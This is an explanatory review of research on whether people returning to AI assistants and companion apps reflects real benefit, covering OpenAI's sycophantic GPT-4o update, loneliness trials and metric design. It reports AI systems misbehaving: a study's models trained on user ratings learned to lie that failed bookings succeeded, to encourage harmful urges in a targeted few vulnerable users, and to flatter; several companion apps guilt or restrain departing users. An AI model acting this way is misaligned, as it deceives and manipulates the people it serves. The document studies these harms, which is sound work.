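The thumbs-up had already caused problems in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of that update. *Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear. Here it included validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

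OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also seems to have made sycophancy worse in some cases.

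Before the release, OpenAI ran tests of several kinds:

- Automated evaluations of abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off.

The company relied on the users' response. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

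That explanation suggests that a slower measure, such as return, might have caught the problem. Neither account reports what happened to return, though the longer one mentions that A/B tests track "usage patterns". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily and weekly return had by then become an important measure at the company.

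The process also resembled the worked example. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared how those did with real users, and the flattering version stood out.

OpenAI says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. In both accounts, people who talked to the model at length sensed a problem that the measurements had missed.

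This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise, but it has gaps. The employees gave no figures, and it isn't clear how long the test ran. The update combined several changes, so people may have come back for the better memory or fresher information despite the flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether users would have tired of it or made a habit of using it.

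Time alone might not have solved the problem, judging by the version that OpenAI restored. That version dated from late March, and the company kept it partly for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The restored version was one of those updates, and it continued to serve hundreds of millions of people.

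Pressure to raise usage continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and included a link to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. A group that small hardly affects a measure averaged over all users.

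### Learning whom to manipulate

A system trained on user feedback can learn to identify such a group and treat it differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, in four settings where bad behavior could earn good ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another model rated the conversations as those users would, and training made the well-rated kinds of reply more likely.

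| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Encourage the urge |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The models learned these behaviors within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when those users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from what it knew about their character. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, these users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that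 wording.

Targeting vulnerable users makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared.

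The obvious remedies worked only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety examples, making them up to three-quarters of the training data. The model did better on safety tests, but its harmful behavior barely declined. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of traveling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

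The simulated users rewarded bad behavior by design, so the experiment can't show how often real people do. It shows that if a few people do, a model can learn to identify them during training. The experiment also used ratings, and no simulated user could leave and decide later whether to come back.

The arithmetic would be similar for return. Suppose everyone uses an assistant three days a week, and a new version leads 2% of them to use it every day while nobody else changes. The average rises 2.7%, from 3 days to 3.08. That is more than the 1.7% Meta gained in breadth when it let its characters create images on request. A company looking at the average couldn't tell whether many people had found the product slightly more useful or a few had become dependent on it.

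### When a companion won't say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, have been doing something similar in public. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say they are leaving. In three sets of records, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest conversations. A goodbye is a clear signal to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

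The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and end each one with a goodbye. They then classified the apps' replies to the goodbyes. On five of the apps, 37.4% were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or implied that the companion would suffer alone. Others hinted at a secret, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

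| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and De Freitas and colleagues take its result as a sign that the behavior depends on what a company designs for. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and Chai, which openly trained its chatbots for engagement, had the lowest rate among the other five apps. The study can't show whether the replies come from training on engagement, from instructions, or from the romantic fiction that language models learn to imitate.

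In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then chose a goodbye to send. Those who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics tested also kept people longer, but by smaller amounts.

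Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The hint of a secret worked by making people curious, while all the tactics provoked some anger, which led people to write back and object. Among a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, people who received the hint were more curious than those who received a plain goodbye, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. They were as susceptible after five minutes of earlier conversation as after fifteen.

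These results are about how long people stay. The only evidence on return comes from a final study, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it on a 100-point scale. The neutral goodbye scored 46, physical restraint 74, a plea not to abandon the companion 70, and a demand for an answer 60. The hint of a secret scored 43, about the same as the neutral goodbye.

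If people behaved as they predicted, training for return would discourage a chatbot from begging its users to stay. It would not discourage the hint, which was also the best tactic for prolonging a conversation. But what people say they would do after one imagined message is weak evidence of what they do after months with a companion they care about.

### Whether return is harder to game than ratings

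The evidence on assistants mixes several outcomes, and only some of it is about people coming back.

| Source | What shaped the replies | Evidence on return | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Continued conversations and retries | Retention over 30 days | Conversation length |
| Nie and colleagues | Mainly annotators' preferences | Share of periods with any use, over a week | Amount of use |
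| OpenAI and Hill and Valentino-DeVries, on GPT-4o | Several rewards, including users' ratings | Daily return, from employees' accounts | Users' preferences and ratings |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated ratings | None | Harmful replies |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Fixed replies in the experiments | Stated intention to quit | Time and messages after a goodbye |

None of these developers trained an assistant directly on whether people came back. Kuaishou did train recommenders that way, but reported only how much people used the app. So the fourth premise has not been tested directly. That would require training a system with increasing pressure to raise return and checking at each stage whether users were better off.

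Return still has the advantage of coming later than a rating. The chatbot that lied about a booking would get its thumbs-up at once, but a real traveler would discover the lie at the airport and probably not use the chatbot again. Training on return would therefore discourage that lie. It would do much less to discourage talking the traveler out of the trip, because a traveler who stays home may never learn that the chatbot failed.

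Flattery is often just as hard to detect. When a user jokingly proposed a café that sold soggy cereal, the April version of GPT-4o said the idea had potential. A person who asked seriously might lose money and blame the chatbot. They might also blame the location, or never open the café and just remember a conversation that made them feel clever. The bad advice would make them less likely to return to the chatbot only in the first case.

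Training for return should therefore remove only the kinds of manipulation that users eventually notice and resent. Measuring return over a longer window gives users more time to notice, but it doesn't help when they have no way of finding out or when the system has changed what they want.

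## How people who keep returning to AI assistants fare

The best evidence on whether AI assistants leave their regular users better off comes from a trial in which users gave them up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned about half to stay off AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from any device.

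| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of seeing people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

An effect of 0.10 SD would make a person of average loneliness less lonely than about 54% of people. The difference between the two groups in time spent socializing also grew as the break went on. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't detectably change.

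Most of these people (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. When Zhao and colleagues asked the longer-break group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described improvement and a similar share described little or no change. In 7.7% of answers, people said they had turned to others for something they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

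### A cost that is hard to notice

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to make a lamb stew instead of phoning their sister. The recipe is good, so they are satisfied and come back the next day with another question. They would probably endorse this use on reflection, because all they lost was a conversation that never took place. Their return and stated satisfaction would both be recorded as good outcomes, though neither measures that loss.

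The longest-standing users, who would score highest on a retention metric, seemed to be harmed most. Loneliness fell more during the break among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, whereas daily time spent on AI made no difference. If account age is in standard deviations, as the other measures are, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.21 SD for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and hardly at all for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer than average.

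This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose when to open their accounts. Early adopters may differ in other ways, such as working alone more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so giving up an assistant changes more.

### What the trial leaves out

The largest gap in the trial is that the researchers asked how long people worked but not how much they got done. Someone who works the same hours without an assistant may finish less or do worse work. A freelancer who saw more of her friends but missed a deadline might reasonably want her assistant back. The trial therefore shows a social harm from using AI, but it doesn't show that people were better off overall when they stopped. The researchers also didn't follow the people who answered the extra questions. Some may have enjoyed being asked,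 and others may have lost an afternoon's work.

The social outcomes are all self-reported. Participants knew they had given up AI, and having to report every day how many people they had met may have led them to make more of an effort to meet people. Giving the control group a one-day break should reduce this problem, but the other group's two-week break was a much bigger commitment. About a quarter of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the longer-break group. Estimates adjusted for dropout were similar, but the adjustment can only correct for differences the researchers measured.

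Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but an estimate that only just reaches significance is often too large. On the other hand, about a fifth of those who finished the longer break had used AI during it, so a complete break might have a somewhat larger effect.

It is also unclear why the effect lasted. Two weeks after the break, the longer-break group said they were using AI less than the control group, but ChatGPT's records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference. People may have kept up the contacts they had renewed. If so, a short break could have lasting benefits even if people return to their earlier level of use. But only 442 people answered the follow-up, and the two loneliness estimates are close enough that the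 apparent growth in the effect could be due to chance.

This trial removed a product instead of improving it, as did the trials that paid people to leave Facebook. An assistant that sometimes suggested asking a colleague might keep its users and do less social harm.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) varied the assistant instead, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants could choose to talk for longer than five minutes, so the amount of use was not randomly assigned.

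| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text (assigned) | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text (assigned) | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice (assigned) | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (chosen) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The figures are regression coefficients. The size of the coefficient in the last row depends on the unit of time, so only its direction can be compared with the others. People who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and more prone to problematic use. They also socialized less.

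That row has the most alarming result, but it is also the weakest evidence of cause. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT for longer and also made them lonelier.

Even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are imperfect, because the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Someone who talks to a text chatbot for six minutes is probably a keener user than someone who talks to an engaging voice for that long, so comparing them undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. The voices' advantages also disappeared among the people who used them most.

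Still, the engaging voice raised use by about 40% over text without any sign that it made the typical user lonelier. This slightly supports the third premise, but the evidence is about engagement. The trial couldn't measure return because it required everyone to come back every day. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month might have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

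The wider project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also examined ordinary use. Software classified more than three million conversations, and the researchers surveyed over 4,000 users and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Records like these are good for finding out who keeps coming back and what they talk about. But those users chose how much to use ChatGPT, so linking their use to their wellbeing has the same problem as the last row of the table.

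### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

The closest thing to a direct test of the premise for assistants is an experiment that varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model using a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

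The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional or political topics throughout. They aimed to track how much people liked the conversations separately from how much they wanted more of them.

People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but never more helpful. On a 100-point scale, the gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, as people tired a little of the warm versions and grew fonder of the cold ones.

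Wanting changed differently. People who used warm versions of the chatbot felt 6.0 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. By the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though their sense that the chatbot understood them had declined.

Kirk and colleagues found no clear improvement in wellbeing from talking to the warm versions. On two scores combined from standard questionnaires, the warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to +0.10). People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the following weeks.

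Making the chatbot warmer raised users' stated satisfaction and their wish for more, but had no detectable effect on their wellbeing. A company that trained an assistant on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people like warmth. Tracking who returns might not correct the error, because users still wanted more after much of the pleasure had faded. Liking, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, so a system rewarded for return would probably settle at that level. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to that peak.

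The evidence on wanting has limits. Participants followed a schedule, so they could not show a stronger desire by coming back more often. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at the end of a month's routine is normal. The model was also far smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. That figure needs careful interpretation, because about 25% of people would land in that group if both trends were random and unrelated. The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When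 warm versions also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

People who had emotional conversations with the model for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. A separate group who talked to the model only once ended the month with about the same emotional health as the people who discussed their feelings, and worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. It looks as though talking about feelings did no harm but used up time that could have gone to something better, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-time and month-long groups.

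### Confiding in a companion

Companion apps are designed for the kind of conversation that Kirk and colleagues had to schedule. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to fictional friends, partners and mentors. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

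People who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing, while those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing. Adding the coefficients in the researchers' models reconciles the two findings.

| Main reason for use | Link between intense use and wellbeing | Link between self-disclosure and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Anything else | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | −0.01 | −0.30 |

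Among people who mainly wanted companionship, heavier use had almost no link with wellbeing, but those who told their chatbots more about themselves were worse off. Among other users, confiding more went with slightly higher wellbeing. The amount of use, which a company can easily count, is therefore a weaker indicator of wellbeing than the purpose of the conversations and what people reveal in them.

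Confiding may be a symptom of distress instead of a cause, just as patients who tell a doctor the most about their pain tend to be the ones in the most pain. In the conversations that some users donated, 60.8% of those with a lot of self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The survey also measured people only once, and the pattern for self-disclosure appeared with only one of the researchers' measures of companionship. Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* goes further than the data support when it quotes the senior researcher, Diyi Yang, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

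People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. The researchers found no sign that these users gained more from it than well-connected users did, which would be expected if chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

A later study comes closer to measuring return. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later and found that 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensely at the start were more likely to have stayed. Those who had used it for companionship or had confided in it were neither more nor less likely to stay. A company would therefore have learned almost nothing from yearly retention about which users had come for companionship, the use associated with lower wellbeing.

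Those who were still heavily engaged after a year had slightly lower wellbeing than their earlier answers predicted, mainly because they spent less time with other people. Likewise, giving up ChatGPT seemed to make people less lonely because they spent more time with others. But the researchers who followed people for a year measured later use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so loneliness could also have come first. Almost two-thirds of the original group didn't answer that survey.

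### When companions help

Other experiments have found that AI companions give users what they want from them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness was about a fifth lower after a session than before it, and on most days it was lower than in a control group. People asked to predict the effect expected about as much relief as others felt. Someone who opens a companion app to feel less lonely may therefore be correctly predicting that it will help, as the first premise requires.

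However, the forecast covers only the evening. Suppose a nightly chat lowers someone's loneliness from 40 to 32, but the habit slowly replaces their calls to friends. A year later, they might start each night at 50 and finish at 42. Each chat would still help, and returning would still be sensible, but they would be lonelier after a chat than they had been before one a year earlier.

There is some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, though none of it is strong. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research that followed people over time. Lonely people later turned to chatbots more, and using chatbots may then have made them lonelier. But chatbot use led to no further decline in social connection, a separate measure, and the researchers urged caution. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of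 LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. If loneliness makes people use chatbots more, an app's high return rate partly reflects how lonely its users already are.

Julian De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, told the *Harvard Gazette* that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But he worries that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports an analysis by De Freitas's team of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two unpopular updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% when Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Users' grief shows how much they wanted the old versions, but not whether those versions had been good for them.

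### Whether any of this is addiction

Researchers disagree about whether anyone is addicted to chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form bonds with chatbots that matter to them, but conclude that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They describe involvement with chatbots as a wide spectrum. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, had questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", citing too little evidence that heavy use damages people's lives.

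The questionnaires are part of the trouble. Some researchers adapt scales for social media or smartphone addiction, while others write their own. The review of mental health harms warns that some of the new scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. For example, a programmer and a lonely teenager might both agree that they would struggle without their chatbot, but for quite different reasons. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another review, describes research that defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment, which blurs the distinction the first reviewers want to keep between addiction and attachment.

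Some people describe something close to compulsion. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users said that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit. But posts from people who join a forum to discuss their addiction can't show how common it is.

This dispute matters less for judging return behavior than one might expect. If addiction is rare, compulsion explains few returns, which supports the second premise, but the third premise can still fail. The people who became less lonely without ChatGPT were mostly using it for practical tasks, and they need not have been addicted to see that result.

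### Which returns track benefit

Return is probably the best guide to what users value when they want practical help and can tell whether they got it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions' charm didn't raise their helpfulness ratings, which suggests that people can judge a chatbot's usefulness separately from how pleasant it is. Someone who keeps bringing an assistant spreadsheet problems is most likely getting them solved. Even then, return reflects the benefit for the task but not the loss of what the task used to involve, such as a chat with a colleague. That omission seems to matter most for people who have used an assistant for years.

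Return behavior is a poor guide to whether giving an AI assistant a warmer personality helps people. Warmth made people want more conversations without improving their health, so if they return more often after such a change, that is weak evidence of benefit unless their wellbeing also improves.

Companionship is the hardest case, because whether people benefit depends on what the conversations replace. A housebound widower who talks to a chatbot at hours when nobody would have called probably benefits, and his daily return reflects that. A student who talks to one instead of going down to dinner may feel just as much relief and return just as often while losing touch with people. Separating companion apps from general assistants wouldn't distinguish these cases, because most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who had turned to AI for company or emotional support had used a general assistant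 such as ChatGPT.

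## Ways to use return without rewarding compulsion

A company that can't tell helpful returns from compulsive ones can still use returns as a reward signal. It can change which returns it counts, compare returns with what users say, or keep some users on an older version to measure the effect of a change. These safeguards correct different errors, and most would still count some compulsive returns.

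### Waiting longer and ignoring quick returns

The simplest safeguard is to measure return over months instead of days, so novelty has time to wear off. Jonathan Stray, whose team ran the six-month trial of rearranged feeds, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that there is "a pretty good argument" that people who return for months or years are getting something out of a product.

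*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into rephrasing their searches, which could look like engagement in a short test, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

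Return also responds slowly. On social media, according to workshop participants, a change to the ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect keeps closing half of the remaining gap each month, then

share of the eventual effect visible after t months = 1 − 0.5^t

A one-week test would show about 15% of the effect, and a three-month test about 88%.

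Over time, the direction of an effect changes much less often than its size. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, decisions made at two weeks would have matched those made at two months 95% of the time. Participants thought published work exaggerates reversals in direction because they make better stories. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, games that charge players too aggressively, and some pricing tests.

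This helps companies that want to predict later return from early return, but it also means that waiting will overturn few decisions. In a Pinterest experiment that lasted more than a year, badges, the small markers on an app's icon, raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. A longer window would have removed almost two-thirds of the gain, but the rest would still have counted as success, even though a badge brings people back whether or not the visit is any good.

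A company can also give less credit to quick returns. A count of daily users already does this, because someone who opens an app 30 times in a day counts once. In the model with two decay rates, discounting quick returns helps only if impulse fades faster than value. It doesn't reduce the credit for scrolling every night out of habit, and it undercounts useful quick returns, such as a cook checking a recipe three times in an hour.

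### Keeping some users on the old version

A *holdout* is a group of users who don't receive new features, so that a company can compare them with users who do. An A/B test usually measures the effect of one change, whereas a holdout can measure the combined effect of a year of changes. This is useful because large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. If a company launches the changes that raised return most in its tests, it will be choosing partly on luck, and the sum of the measured gains will overstate their real effect. A holdout gives an estimate without that bias.

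The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. It also recommends that platforms measure and disclose harm to at-risk groups. Publishing the results would fill a large gap in the evidence, since companies now choose which long tests the public hears about.

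A holdout's usefulness depends on which outcomes it tracks. The institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines its goal as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which is close to what they would endorse on reflection. It prefers evidence from settings that users choose themselves, but accepts surveys, or predictions based on them, where few people use those settings. Widespread regret or loss of self-control is a sign that a design is failing its users. In *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the institute also questions the assumption that engagement, even over the long term, is a suitable proxy for value, and a year-long holdout that tracked only return would not test that assumption.

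General wellbeing is probably the wrong outcome to track instead. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its redesigned ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in wellbeing. They say that even large ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 6,300 completed surveys in each group. Narrower questions are more likely to reveal a change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, although general wellbeing didn't change. Questions about regret and lost control are similarly specific.

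Most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter, according to the institute, and small ones can't easily spare the users. A holdout compares a new product with last year's, so if people were already using last year's version compulsively, the two groups may look equally healthy. The groups also aren't fully separate, because people in the holdout see posts from friends who have the new version.

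### Return as a check instead of a target

A company could optimize for something else, such as predicted satisfaction, and use return only as a *guardrail*, a check to catch changes that drive people away. For example, it might launch a change if satisfaction rises and monthly return falls by no more than 0.1%. Because the system isn't rewarded for raising return, the measure is much less subject to Goodhart's law.

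Experiments with notifications suggest that useful changes can pass this check. Instagram sent far fewer notifications by concentrating on those that would affect whether someone visited, and Meta saw no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a live test of a system that accounted for each notification's effect on later behavior. The best version sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and daily users increased.

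Using return as a guardrail risks blocking changes that users would endorse. Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world" after visits fell. Such a guardrail could also block changes that help people finish and leave, which is the stated aim of Hinge, a dating app "designed to be deleted".

Hinge also asks people how their dates went, which could help it distinguish those who left happy from those who gave up. When a change makes people return less, other companies could similarly investigate why instead of automatically rejecting the change. They could ask people who now visit less whether they are pleased about it. They could also keep the test running, since Facebook's visits took months to recover after it cut notifications.

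Some developers instead use return to choose the reward and other measures to check it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an AI assistant trained to earn "Love" reactions, partly because they correlated with long-term retention. Over ten earlier updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. But the researchers warn that the score would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone. They recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy, instruction following and safety. A check for flattery also belongs on that list, given OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings.

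### Crediting only worthwhile visits

A *joint model* combines return with what people say about their visits, using predicted answers for everyone who didn't answer a survey. The company has to calibrate these predictions against a random sample of real answers. If the model gives a group of visits an 80% chance of being worthwhile, but only 60% of the people surveyed say their visit was, the company needs to lower the estimates. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses the kind of data this requires, pairing records of how people behaved after seeing AI-written search summaries with their own satisfaction scores.

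The obvious reward is

credit = number of returns × chance that a visit is worthwhile

This can still favor compulsion. Suppose someone scrolls every night and finds one visit in five worthwhile, while someone else plans meals once a week and finds nine visits in ten worthwhile. The scroller earns 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 credits a week and the planner only 0.9. The company also has to penalize visits that people don't find worthwhile, for instance with

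credit = number of returns × (chance that a visit is worthwhile − 0.5)

Now the scroller gets a reward of −2.1 and the planner gets +0.4. The cutoff of 0.5 is a judgment about how many disappointing visits one good visit can make up for.

Kuaishou uses survey answers directly in its video ranking. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so Kuaishou gets an answer for less than one view in 10,000. Because clicks and watch time would outweigh so few answers, the researchers gave the answers their own small part of the model and added a training step that pushes the main ranking to favor satisfying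 videos over dissatisfying ones. They report that satisfaction improved in live tests.

Li and colleagues checked the survey question by comparing people's answers with their behavior. People engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others. This is reassuring, but a survey is most useful when it disagrees with behavior, as when someone watches to the end and wishes they hadn't. The question also appears once a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, which is too early if they don't regret watching until the next morning. A joint model of return would need survey answers about whole visits, preferably collected some time afterwards.

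Some evidence suggests that a company can aim for satisfaction without reducing return. *SaFRO* (2026) reports a 60-day test in Kuaishou's video search, where a ranking designed around satisfaction replaced one that optimized engagement. People rephrased their searches 0.319% less often, which suggests that they found what they wanted sooner, and the new ranking's lead in retention grew over the 60 days. Watch time also rose by 0.611%, so the result doesn't show what would happen if satisfaction and engagement conflicted.

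A joint model misses whatever its survey misses. For example, if a lonely person enjoys chatting with an assistant every day, the model would give those chats full credit, regardless of what they replaced. The model also needs to be checked against survey answers it wasn't trained on, because a system rewarded for predicted answers may learn to raise the predictions without improving the actual answers.

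### Return when nothing prompts it

A company can learn why people return by removing one of the reasons, for example by turning off notifications for a random group of users and measuring how many still come back. If 60% of users return each week with notifications on and 45% with them off, a quarter of weekly return depends on notifications. If a new version raises return only in the group with notifications on, it probably prompts people more effectively without serving them better.

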